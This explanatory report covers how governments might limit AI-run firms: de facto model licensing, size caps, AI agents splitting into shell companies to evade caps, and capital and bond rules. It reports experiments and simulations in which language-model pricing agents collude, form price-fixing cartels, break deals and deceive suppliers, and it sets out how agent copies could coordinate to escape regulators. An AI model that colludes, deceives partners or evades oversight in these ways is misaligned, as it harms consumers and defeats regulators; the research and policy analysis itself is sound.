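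Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded in June that the United States had a licensing system in practice, because the treatment of OpenAI suggested that the government had not simply singled out Anthropic. The legal publication Lawfare reached the same conclusion in October. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details.

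Secrecy is the main weakness of this system. A developer can't prepare for an unpublished test, and a court can't easily judge whether officials applied it fairly. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary and suggests that the withdrawal had more to do with a dispute between the administration and Anthropic over military uses of Claude than with any danger. Nobody has proved this, but the secrecy makes it hard to rule out. The James Madison Institute warns that a government that can block a company's revenue can demand unrelated concessions.

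Three proposals in Congress would give model regulation a basis in law, but none had passed by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to true licensing, because a developer would need approval before it released an advanced model.
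- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast the abilities of AI models grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related proposal in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. A developer with a much stronger new model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. If each generation took six months to build, a 90-day wait would cut the number of generations in three years from six to four.

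David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they bind. Large developers can pay for evaluators and withstand delays more easily than small ones. But the wait would mainly affect companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and a newcomer whose model was a year behind might never have to wait. Mandatory assessments and testing are more likely than the wait to favour large companies, unless the law exempts small ones.

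Slower progress in AI models would make agents improve more slowly, which might limit the profits of the firms they run. But an AI-run firm could still buy more computers and run more copies of a model that regulators had already approved.

### Licensing growth

Arbel and colleagues briefly suggest that voters could limit A-corps more directly, by adopting licensing rules that tie an A-corp's size to its record of trustworthiness. They do not explain how this would work, but Utah's stages could serve as a model.

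A new AI-run firm might start with permission to hold $10 million in assets and to work in one industry. Every two years, a regulator would examine its accounts, the complaints and court judgments against it, and a random sample of its decisions. The asset limit would double if the record was good, and stay the same or fall if the firm had broken the law or hidden something. A public registry of A-corps could show each firm's current limit, so that banks and sellers of land or computers could refuse a deal that would put the firm over it.

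A limit that doubles every two years rises by about 41% a year and would reach about $10 billion after 20 years. It would restrain a firm that tripled in size every year, but not one that grew by 10% a year. To stop slow growth as well, the steps would have to shrink as the firm got larger or end at a fixed maximum, and India's 1969 law on large expansions had neither feature.

A good record at one size is also weak evidence of how a firm will behave at a larger one, because an AI planning a treacherous turn would have a good record too. However good a firm's record, the regulator could cap its size at a level where the regulator could still close it without seriously damaging the economy.

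It is also unclear whose record would count. An A-corp could replace the model that runs it and keep the reputation the old model had earned. Hadfield and Koh ask whether agents should be able to sell their records, and warn that some may erase or falsify them. A regulator could cut the limit whenever a firm changed its owner or main model, but this would discourage firms from switching to safer models.

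Rewarding long records would also favour established firms. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 model by Koh and Li in which customers concentrate on the few agents with long and favourable records, even when this is inefficient. Counting only the last few years would help newcomers catch up. But if newcomers could expand easily, an owner whose firm had reached its limit could start another.

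## Could an AI escape a size limit by splitting into many agents?

An AI-run firm that reaches a size cap could divide itself into several companies, each small enough to be legal. Existing law would cover the simplest case, in which one owner openly holds all the companies. It would probably not cover copies of an agent that have different owners but pursue the same goal.

### Why splitting is cheap for software

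A human firm that splits in two needs a second set of managers, and the contracts and supervision used to control them cost money and leave records. An AI agent can copy itself, and each copy starts with the same training, instructions and memories.

Copies may also be able to coordinate without a contract or a message. Before it splits, the agent can decide that one copy will buy farmland, another will buy warehouses, and no copy will bid against another. Each copy will remember this plan. If a drought then makes farmland a bad investment, each copy can predict what the others will do by working out what it would do in their position. It will often be right because the others reason in the same way. It is uncertain how reliably today's agents could do this, and it would get harder as the copies' experiences diverged.

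### What a split would earn

Suppose the cap is $1 billion in assets and an agent controls $10 billion. It divides the money among ten shell companies that appear independent, and each costs $2 million a year for a nominal owner, accountants and fees. If the $9 billion above the cap earns 20% a year, splitting brings in $1.8 billion a year and costs $20 million.

If the authorities have a 5% chance of discovering the split each year, a fine deters it only if 5% of the fine exceeds the yearly gain of about $1.8 billion. The fine would have to be about $36 billion, but the agent controls only $10 billion and could not pay the rest. Seizing all $10 billion would impose an expected cost of only $500 million a year. For seizure to deter the split, the chance of discovery would have to be about 18% a year.

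The example overstates the agent's gain from splitting, because without the split the firm could pay out the $9 billion and its owners could invest it elsewhere. If they earned 8% on it, splitting would add only about $1.1 billion a year, but the deterrent fine would still be about $21 billion. The threat of prison might deter the people who lend their names to the shells, because it does not depend on how much money they have.

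### Why tests cannot show how many agents there are

Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that one party on a large computer network can pose as many unless a central authority vouches for identities or some very unrealistic conditions hold. His proof assumes that the participants begin as strangers and know each other only through messages. It otherwise favours the defenders by assuming that every message arrives and nobody can break the encryption.

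A participant in such a network can test newcomers directly, for example by giving each one a hard puzzle to solve within a time limit. But an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can pass as any number, because it can reuse the same machines.

Participants could instead accept anyone whom enough others vouch for. A large enough group of attackers can then vouch for as many invented newcomers as it likes. Even a single weak attacker can pass as several newcomers if participants run their tests at different times. For example, if there are 1,000 honest participants and a newcomer needs 50 of them to vouch for it, the attacker can show a different identity to each group of 50, for a total of 20 identities.

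Preventing an AI from escaping a size limit this way would require participants with nearly equal resources, tests that everyone runs at the same moment, and more participants vouching for each newcomer than there are attackers. AI-run firms would have very unequal resources. A firm with $10 billion could pass any wealth test a thousand times if a firm with $10 million could pass it once.

Governments, however, can act as the central authority that Douceur's network lacks. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate such attacks. The authority must give everyone exactly one identity, which in practice requires a manual or in-person check. Such a check is possible for humans but not yet for agents, so a register could identify the human behind each company without revealing that ten companies with ten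 owners all serve one agent.

Auction theorists have looked for rules that work even if nobody can count the participants. They call a rule false-name-proof if no one can gain by using extra names. Many sensible rules fail this test. Suppose two plots of land are for sale, and each winner pays the value the other bidders lose because it took part. Ann values each plot at $6 million. Bob wants both plots or neither, and values the pair at $8 million. If Ann bids under her own name, she wins both plots and pays $8 million, which is what Bob loses. If she bids for each plot under a different name, she still wins both but pays $4 million in total. Each name pays $2 million, because the other bidders (Bob and Ann's other name) get $6 million of value when it takes part and would get $8 million if it didn't.

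An auction is false-name-proof if no bidder can gain by using several identities. Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara proved in 2004 that when several goods are for sale and bidders are free to stay away, no such auction can always give the goods to those who value them most. Size limits face a similar conflict. A size cap cannot be false-name-proof, because it is meant to treat one large firm more harshly than ten small ones. A flat 10% tax is false-name-proof, since a firm with $10 billion would owe the same total if it split into ten firms with $1 billion each.

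A yearly fee on each company could remove the gain from splitting, but only if it were too high for almost all ordinary businesses to pay. In the example, each extra shell lets the agent keep another $1 billion invested at 20%, so the fee would have to be nearly $200 million. A cap therefore needs aggregation rules, which count separate entities as one.

### Rules based on ownership

Lawmakers have long dealt with firms that split up to reduce their taxes. Until the 1970s, US corporations paid a lower rate on their first $25,000 of profit, and some businesses formed many companies to use the lower rate many times. In 1969 Congress decided to phase in a limit of one $25,000 allowance for each "controlled group" of companies. Companies are in the same group if a parent owns at least 80% of them, or if the same five or fewer people own most of each. This test is easy to apply, but it would miss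 copies of an AI agent that have different owners.

US antitrust law also gives great weight to ownership. In *Copperweld* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary count as one party because they have a "complete unity of interest". It left open how to treat a partly owned subsidiary. Copies of an agent might have the same unity of interest even if they had different owners.

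But in *American Needle* (2010), a case about the National Football League, the U.S. Supreme Court asked whether the parties were "separate economic actors pursuing separate economic interests". The Congressional Research Service explains that the league's 32 teams were, because they are separately owned businesses that compete for players and fans. A court would probably treat ten copies of an AI agent with ten owners the same way.

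Companies accused of fixing prices together want to count as one firm, because a single firm cannot conspire with itself. A firm that had split into ten companies to get under a size cap would want the same treatment in a price-fixing case, while still having the cap applied to each company separately. A legislature could prevent this by counting companies together under the cap if they had claimed in court to be one.

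### Rules based on control

EU competition law treats several companies as one "economic unit" if the links between them are close enough. In *Sumal*, a Spanish company had bought two trucks from a subsidiary of Daimler, and Daimler had taken part in a price-fixing cartel. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2021) held that the buyer could claim compensation from the subsidiary by proving that economic, organisational and legal links made Daimler and the subsidiary a single unit, and that the subsidiary's business was connected to the cartel.

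*Court of Justice Sumal Judgment Civil Liability of Subsidiary*, a commentary on the case, describes such a unit as a single organisation of people and assets that pursues a specific economic aim over the long term. This description comes closer than the ownership tests to recognising a shared goal. But a regulator would also have to show that the copies formed one organisation, which would be difficult if they had different owners and never communicated.

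EU countries can also treat legally independent companies as one taxpayer for value added tax if they have close financial, economic and organisational links, as in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Finanzamt T v S* (2022). AI copies with different owners could usually avoid the financial link.

Under the US Treasury's rules on reporting large holdings of government securities, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a company can count as separate from the rest of its group only if it has barriers against sharing trading information with the group, does not exist to get round the rules, and has its own decision-makers, who do not do the same job elsewhere in the group. These conditions work for human traders, who cannot know what a colleague plans unless someone tells them. But ten copies of an AI agent could obey the ban on sharing information and still follow the same plan,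 because each copy would remember it.

### Rules based on a common plan

Commodities regulation has come closest to addressing the problem of identical copies. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how many contracts a speculator may hold in goods such as wheat. Under the CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016), traders must add together the positions in all accounts whose trading they control or in which they own at least 10%, unless an exemption applies. They must also include the positions of anyone they have an express or implied agreement with. Copies with different owners would fall under the rule if the CFTC could prove such an agreement.

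The rule also covers a trader who holds stakes in several funds with "substantially identical trading strategies", however small the stakes. But it adds up only that trader's share of each fund and leaves the funds separate. The campaign group Better Markets argued that the CFTC should also pool the positions of all traders who follow a commodity index, because they use a common program and this amounts to an implied agreement, but the final rule did not adopt this idea. Even the narrower requirement has little force, because CFTC staff will not recommend action against traders who ignore it unless they wilfully evade the limits, according to Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief* (2025).

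US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Anyone who breaks up a larger sum to avoid the report commits a crime called structuring, even if they earned the money honestly. Because the crime depends on purpose, separate ownership is no defence. Someone who has ten friends deposit $9,000 each to avoid the report is also guilty.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act similarly bans online platforms from splitting up their services to stay below its size thresholds. These thresholds, such as at least 45 million monthly users of a service in the EU, help determine which platforms face the Act's stricter duties. If a company splits its services anyway, the European Commission can still apply those duties. But the Act defines a company as a group under common control, so it too might miss copies with different owners.

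A ban on splitting to avoid a size cap could cover shell companies with different owners if prosecutors could prove the purpose of the split. The agent's instructions or stored notes from before the split might contain the plan. But if ten people had each bought the same agent independently, there would be no plan to find.

Whether the law should pool those ten people's firms depends on what the cap is for. A cap meant to stop any one person from becoming too powerful has worked if ten owners have $1 billion each. But separate ownership does little to stop one AI's goal from taking over the economy if the copies all work towards it. Pooling every firm that uses the same model would go too far, because three companies supply most agents and the rule would treat thousands of unrelated shops as one business.

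### Would the copies work together?

Copies of an agent do not always have the same interests. If two copies run different companies and each is told to maximise its own company's profit, they will compete, as two traders with the same training would. They share an aim only if the goal does not depend on who achieves it, such as producing as many computer chips as possible. Most commercial instructions favour a particular company or owner, so copies with different owners would often be rivals, unless they learned to keep prices high without an agreement.

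Copies can also develop different goals. Arbel and colleagues point out that an agent's goals come partly from its instructions and accumulated memories, which can change after a split. They also expect an AI manager to share full control only with AIs whose goals it trusts, which would discourage some splits. In the example, however, copies would have to abandon the plan at a rate of about 20% a year before the expected losses from the nine extra shells cancelled out the gain.

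The human owners may be a bigger obstacle. Each legally owns a company worth $1 billion and could dismiss the agent and keep the money, which is far more tempting than a share of $2 million a year. The agent could protect itself by having a single lender finance all the shells, or by reserving a right to replace their owners, but regulators look for these links when they decide who controls a company.

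Shells may leave other traces. They might share cloud accounts and suppliers, make the same mistake on the same day, or never bid against one another. In Douceur's example, an attacker can save effort by solving the puzzles for several false identities together, but the solutions then match, which can expose the attacker.

A regulator with bank and cloud records could search for such matches automatically. A match would justify an investigation but would not prove common control, because unrelated firms that rent the same model would also behave alike. Cloud records would help little if each shell ran its agent on its own computers, though inspectors could check the building and electricity bill of any shell that had its own data centre.

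## Is it illegal for pricing agents to collude without agreeing?

It is generally legal in the United States and the European Union for pricing agents to keep prices high just by reacting to one another, which economists call tacit collusion. Both jurisdictions ban rivals from coordinating their prices through an agreement or some other contact, but they do not ban high prices as such. Agents from separate firms can collude tacitly even if each pursues only its own firm's profit, and they don't need to be copies of one agent or have a common controller.

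### How rivals can collude without talking

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each earns $1,000 a day if both charge the competitive price, and $1,500 if both charge a high price. If only one charges the high price, it earns $500 and the other earns $2,500. On any single day, a station therefore earns more by charging the competitive price, whatever the other does.

But the stations compete every day. Suppose each charges the high price until the other undercuts it, and the competitive price from then on. A station that undercuts makes $1,000 more on the first day than if it had kept its price high, and $500 less on every later day. After three days the gain is gone, and from the fourth day the station is worse off.

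A station's best choice therefore depends on how much it values future profit. Let δ be what a dollar earned tomorrow is worth today. Keeping the price high is worth 1,500/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth 2,500 + 1,000δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it high is the better choice if δ is at least 2/3, which means the station values tomorrow's dollar at about 67 cents or more.

Human sellers often fail to collude in this way because they notice price cuts too late. If the rival took ten days to react, the station would first gain an extra $10,000 by undercutting, then take another 20 days to lose it. If the rival's software reacted within a minute, the gain would be about 70 cents.

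The theory shows that high prices can last, but so can competitive ones. If two stations always charge the competitive price, neither can earn more by charging something else. Researchers have therefore run experiments to see which prices agents settle on.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and the Supreme Court has made it hard to sue without evidence of one. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers sued the big regional telephone companies for staying out of one another's territories. The Court dismissed the case because each company could have had its own reasons not to expand. A complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, such as secret meetings, and plaintiffs need those facts before they can demand the companies' internal documents.

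The law professor Donald Turner defended a narrow definition of agreement in 1962. He argued that a sensible seller takes its rivals' likely reactions into account, and that a court can hardly order it to ignore them. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that the antitrust laws could also be used against tacit collusion, as Crane notes. US courts have mostly sided with Turner.

EU law also bans "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly cooperate without going as far as an agreement. One exchange of information about future prices can be enough. But the Court of Justice held in 1975 that firms may still adapt intelligently to what their competitors do, as long as they have no direct or indirect contact with them. *Agentic AI*, a briefing from the law firm Linklaters (Prompers, Ford and colleagues, 2026), confirms that purely parallel conduct is lawful, and adds that it is hard to tell apart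 from illegal price signalling.

### Programs that learn to set prices

Emilio Calvano and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2020. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of how much each earns in the long run. Two such programs repeatedly set prices for competing firms, with no way to communicate. They usually earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made over competing firms. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. With four firms, the share fell to 56%.

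Critics replied that real businesses could not use such programs. In the main version of the experiment, the programs took an average of about 850,000 rounds to learn. A shop that changed its price once a day would need more than 2,300 years, though a shop that changed it every minute would need less than two. The programs also lose money while they experiment, and a smarter competitor can exploit them.

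Another criticism is that the programs may have stopped experimenting too soon. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2023 study by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, in which forcing programs to experiment more pushed prices towards the competitive level. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues tested seven other standard learning methods in a market where two firms sell identical products and the cheaper one gets every customer. After ten million rounds, prices were near the competitive level in 25 of the 28 possible pairings. Two of the three exceptions involved a method called UCB. When two UCB programs competed, prices stayed close to the maximum.

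Evidence from a real market suggests that the risk extends beyond simulations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations must report price changes to a public database, so the researchers had detailed data and the stations could see one another's prices almost immediately. The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as faster reactions to rivals.

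Among stations that adopted the software, profit margins rose only at those with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. The 2020 version of the study put that rise at 28%. It began about a year after both stations had switched, as one would expect if the programs needed time to learn. The study cannot show how the software kept prices up, or whether competing stations had the same supplier.

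### Pricing by language models

Language models don't need a long training period in each market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms in a market like Calvano's. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices and kept its own notes, but could not send messages. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. A product that cost $1 to make would sell for $1.47 under competition and for $1.92 if a monopolist owned both firms.

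Within 300 rounds, prices were well above the competitive level. Small differences in the wording of the instructions changed them considerably. Agents told that a price below the competitor's usually sells more charged about $1.69 on average. Prices were even higher when the agents were instead reminded not to undermine profitability, and profits came close to a monopolist's. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with the second wording and GPT-5.2, and the price averaged $1.79.

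The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers went back to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set higher prices.

High prices do not prove, however, that either agent would punish a price cut. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested this by copying a market mid-run, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price, and comparing the other agent's response with what it did in the original. Q-learning programs punished the cut, as Calvano's had. Of nine language-model agents that set prices without special training, only one, running GPT-5.2, punished it. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one, and some followed fixed rules regardless of what their rival did.

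The results in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) also suggest that some of what looks like collusion may be poor pricing, which better agents might correct. In a small pilot with the newer model GPT-6-Luna, prices settled near the monopoly level in three of five markets. In the other two they stayed above it, which costs both sellers and buyers money. New agents tended to start near the maximum price mentioned in their instructions.

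Better agents might also learn to collude by punishing price cuts. Tran and Yu trained a small language model against a rival that kept undercutting it, and the model learned to match each cut. Two copies of the trained model then earned nearly as much as a cartel would. In four of nine training runs, the copies also responded to a 10% price cut strongly enough to make it unprofitable.

How a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of both firms' prices and set a new price every round. Agents that received summaries and revised their plans only every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices.

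*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how differences between competing agents affected prices, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents told to maximise profit over a long period charged 22% more than the competitive price. The gap fell to 10% if one of them was told to care only about the short term, and to 7% if one had less data about its rival's past prices. When a language model competed with a Q-learning program, prices were 2% to 8% above the competitive level. Pairing a large language model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

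Adding sellers eventually brought prices closer to the competitive level. Agents charged 36% more than the competitive price in markets with three sellers, 11% more with four and 3% more with five. These results suggest that tacit collusion is a danger mainly in markets with few sellers and similar agents. Similar agents may be common, since three companies supply most agents.

### Agents that openly fix prices

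Agents that can message each other sometimes make agreements. In a simulation in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents with a shared chat channel agreed on a fixed high price in the first round.

Andon Labs, the company behind the AI-run café in Stockholm, also runs a simulation in which models manage competing vending machines. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in that simulation in February 2026. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to propose price-fixing, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

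In a later test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three were buying drinks for $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15 (Reece, 2026, quoting TechCrunch). When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14.

The newest results are more encouraging. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that none of the three models colluded, though all deceived their suppliers. The three met in only four games, too few to show that developers have solved the problem of collusion.

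If real companies' agents made such a deal by email, the companies would probably be liable, even if one of them cheated on it. Prompers and colleagues quote the European Commission's guidelines, under which an algorithm "remains under the firm's control", just as an employee does. Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Justice Department, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." US law is less settled on whether two firms have agreed to anything if no human at either knew about the deal. A criminal case would be harder still, because prosecutors have to prove intent.

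### Four kinds of algorithmic collusion

In their 2016 book *Virtual Competition*, the law professors Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke distinguish four ways pricing software can raise prices. In the "messenger" scenario, people agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the plan. This is plainly illegal. In 2015 a man who sold posters on Amazon pleaded guilty in the United States to agreeing on prices with competitors and writing code to apply them.

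In a "hub and spoke" arrangement, competitors all take their prices from one supplier, which may also collect their data. Existing law covers this if the competitors knew what they were joining. In the 2016 *Eturas* case, a Lithuanian booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court could presume that agencies that knew about the message had taken part in collusion, unless they had objected or otherwise distanced themselves. But using the same supplier is not enough by itself. A US appeals court ruled in 2025 that Las Vegas hotels did not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software.

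Many AI-run firms will rent their agents from the same few companies. If a supplier trained its models on customers' pricing decisions, information could pass from one competitor to another, which would bring the firms closer to a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Fish and colleagues prevented this in their experiment by keeping their agents' queries out of the models' training data.

The "predictable agent" is pricing software that a firm chooses on its own because the software reacts to rivals quickly and predictably. If every firm does the same, prices can rise without any agreement. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to act under its separate power to stop "unfair methods of competition". But in 1984 an appeals court refused to let it punish parallel pricing practices without evidence of anticompetitive intent, or proof that the firms had no legitimate business reason for them. An email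 in which a manager praised the software for ending price wars might be evidence of that intent.

In the "digital eye" scenario, firms set their software to maximise profit, and it learns without further instruction that high prices are more profitable. The firms make no agreement and may not intend to collude. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks GPT-4 whether it would collude and gets the answer that it would not. The merchant could then use it in good faith and still end up charging collusive prices. Current law generally doesn't cover this scenario, which most of the experiments reproduce.

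Applying existing law to agents does not close this gap. On 30 October 2026, the UK regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications published a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, which outlines how existing law applies to personal AI agents. But even a business that is responsible for everything its pricing agent does is not liable if those actions are legal.

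### RealPage and the new state laws

US authorities have so far concentrated on hub-and-spoke arrangements. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential lease data, which the software used to help them keep rents up.

The two sides announced a settlement in November 2025. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend current rents, and to train its models on such data only once it is at least 12 months old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

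Keppo and colleagues think their result on unequal data supports the theory behind the case. But the settlement deals with confidential data, whereas the agents in most of these experiments needed only their rivals' posted prices, which shops and petrol stations display to everyone.

A New York law banned a similar practice in December 2025. Landlords may not set rents with software that collects data from several property owners and recommends prices to them. The ban applies even if the data is public, but it covers only housing.

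California's law, in force since January 2026, covers "common pricing algorithms" in every industry. These are algorithms that two or more businesses use and that rely on competitors' data to set or influence prices. A firm may not use one as part of a conspiracy, or coerce another firm into adopting the prices it recommends. California also made it easier to sue than under *Twombly*, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Two shops that separately rented the same agent might be using a common pricing algorithm, but they would break the law only if there was also a conspiracy or coercion.

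### Proposals to close the gap

Jonathan Baker, a law professor and former chief economist at the Federal Trade Commission, has suggested that courts could presume an agreement when rivals' algorithms arrive at coordinated prices. The firms would then have to show that they had acted independently. Plaintiffs would not have to look for evidence of secret meetings that never took place. But a court would still need a way to recognise coordination. If high prices were enough to show it, the presumption would also apply to the agents in *Sticky Collusion* that charged more than a monopolist would and hurt their own firms. An innocent firm might also struggle to rebut the presumption, because nobody can fully explain why a language model chose a price.

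In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed making it illegal to use pricing algorithms that reward rivals for keeping prices high and punish those that don't, because collusion depends on such rewards and punishments. A person's strategy exists only in their head, but investigators can read a program's code or feed it invented market data and watch how it responds. Tran and Yu's experiment works much like the second test.

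Their results also show how hard it would be to identify punishment. A firm that considers only today's profit will still match roughly 30% to 45% of a rival's price cut, because that is its best response. A regulator would have to decide how much larger a cut counts as punishment. The ban would also miss software that keeps prices high without punishing anyone, such as the UCB programs that stayed near the maximum price while learning only from their own profits. Bichler and colleagues warn that auditors cannot rely on examining the model and its prompt, because an agent's behaviour depends on the data it sees as well as its instructions.

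A more radical option is liability for outcomes, which would penalize a firm if its prices stayed too far above the competitive level, whatever the cause. This would cover every kind of collusion. But the experimenters know the competitive price is $1.47 only because they wrote the formula for demand. A regulator would have to estimate that price, and might punish a firm whose product was just better or scarcer. For a firm with thousands of products, the rule would amount to price regulation.

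Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed a narrower test in 2024. It uses data a firm's own algorithm has collected to check whether the algorithm kept passing up prices that would have earned the firm more, given what its rivals were charging. An algorithm that avoids profitable price cuts would fail. The firm would have to keep good records, but the regulator would not need to know the competitive price.

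Regulators could also test and certify agents before they make market decisions, as *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) recommends. In one of its experiments, adding Wikipedia's definition of a cartel to the instructions lowered the average price to $1.474, almost exactly the competitive level. This remedy is very cheap, but owners have no reason to adopt it voluntarily because it lowers their profits. It may also be unreliable, as Prompers and colleagues warn that agents may treat an order to obey antitrust law as secondary to making a profit.

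### Why tacit collusion matters for growth

Tacit collusion could give several separate firms the market power of one large firm, even if each stayed under a size cap and none bought another. An aggregation rule would not count them together, because they would have no common owner, controller or plan.

Higher profits would also help them grow. In Fish and colleagues' test of GPT-5.2, profits were about 22% above the competitive level, and a similar rise in a firm's return would make it grow proportionally faster. The firm would have to invest much of the money in other markets, because high prices reduce sales in its own. High prices would also attract new competitors, unless a barrier such as licensing rules or a shortage of land kept them out.

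An agent with an open-ended goal may be especially inclined to collude, because it plans to reinvest for decades and so should value future profits highly. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, the agents told to think long-term charged the most. An agent that wants to outgrow its rivals may be less inclined to collude, since undercutting them takes away their customers and the profits they would have reinvested.

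Governments would need to consider this when they cap or break up AI-run firms. Splitting a monopoly into three firms that run the same agent might leave prices almost as high as before. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices came close to the competitive level only when there were five sellers, so a cap of 20% of each market would be safer than one of 33%. Requiring the successor firms to use different kinds of pricing software might also help.

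## Can capital requirements, bonds and insurance limit what AI agents risk?

Capital requirements, bonds and compulsory insurance can make an AI-run firm bear the cost of the risks it takes, as long as somebody can estimate those risks. They address a gap in the law of damages, which is that a firm cannot pay more than it owns. They are much weaker as limits on growth, because a firm that is safe, or rich enough to cover its own losses, can keep growing.

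### The judgment-proof problem

A person or firm is judgment-proof if it is too poor to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986) shows in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such parties will take less care than they should, and may take up activities whose risks to other people outweigh the benefits. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm, for example, has only $30,000 to lose.

Suppose an AI-run firm owns $10 million and has a 1% chance this year of causing $1 billion of harm, perhaps by crashing a payment network. A $2 million precaution would halve that chance, cutting the expected harm to society from $10 million to $5 million. But the firm can lose only the $10 million it owns, so its own expected loss would fall by only $50,000, from $100,000 to $50,000. The firm would need about $400 million at stake for the precaution to pay for itself, because halving the chance of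 harm saves the firm, on average, 0.5% of what it stands to lose.

This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took reasonable care owes nothing. Spending the $2 million would then remove the firm's whole expected liability instead of half of it, and the precaution would be worth the money once the firm had about $200 million at stake. In Shavell's model, too, a negligence rule makes poorer firms more careful. But a court first has to decide what reasonable care is, and nobody has settled that for AI agents.

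AI-run firms may fit this theory better than human-run firms do. A manager whose company causes a disaster can lose their career and sometimes go to prison, but an agent faces neither risk. The threat of damages may still deter an A-corp, as Arbel and colleagues argue, but only up to the value of its assets.

Owners can also make a firm judgment-proof on purpose. William Carlton controlled ten New York taxi companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum legal insurance of $10,000 per cab. One of the cabs injured John Walkovszky, who sued Carlton. New York's highest court held in 1966 that splitting up the business and carrying so little insurance was not enough to make Carlton personally liable. An AI-run firm could set up thousands of such companies to do its riskiest work.

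### Minimum capital, bonds and compulsory insurance

The simplest remedy is to ban any firm with less than a set amount of its own money. In the example, a minimum of $400 million would make the precaution worthwhile, but it would shut out almost every small firm, including careful ones. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but is so unlikely to have an accident that the expected harm is about $100,000. An owner who can pay $100,000 should be allowed to run the plant, but a rule requiring $2 million in assets might prevent the owner from doing so.

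In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) proves that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm. A firm that could pay for nearly all the harm already behaves almost as it should, so excluding it from the market does more damage than good.

A bond is money that a firm deposits before it starts work and forfeits if it breaks the rules. The owners cannot spend or hide the money, and the regulator can take it before anyone has suffered harm. If inspectors had a 50% chance of noticing that the firm in the example had skipped its $2 million precaution, a $4 million bond would be enough, because the expected loss from skipping the precaution would equal its cost. A bond can therefore be far smaller than $400 million if inspectors can detect the misconduct before the accident.

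The money has to actually be available, though. A 1977 US law requires coal companies to post bonds guaranteeing that they will restore the land they mine. Some states let large companies "self-bond", promising to pay instead of depositing anything. In 2015 and 2016, three of the largest coal companies, Alpha, Arch and Peabody, went bankrupt with more than $2 billion of these promises outstanding.

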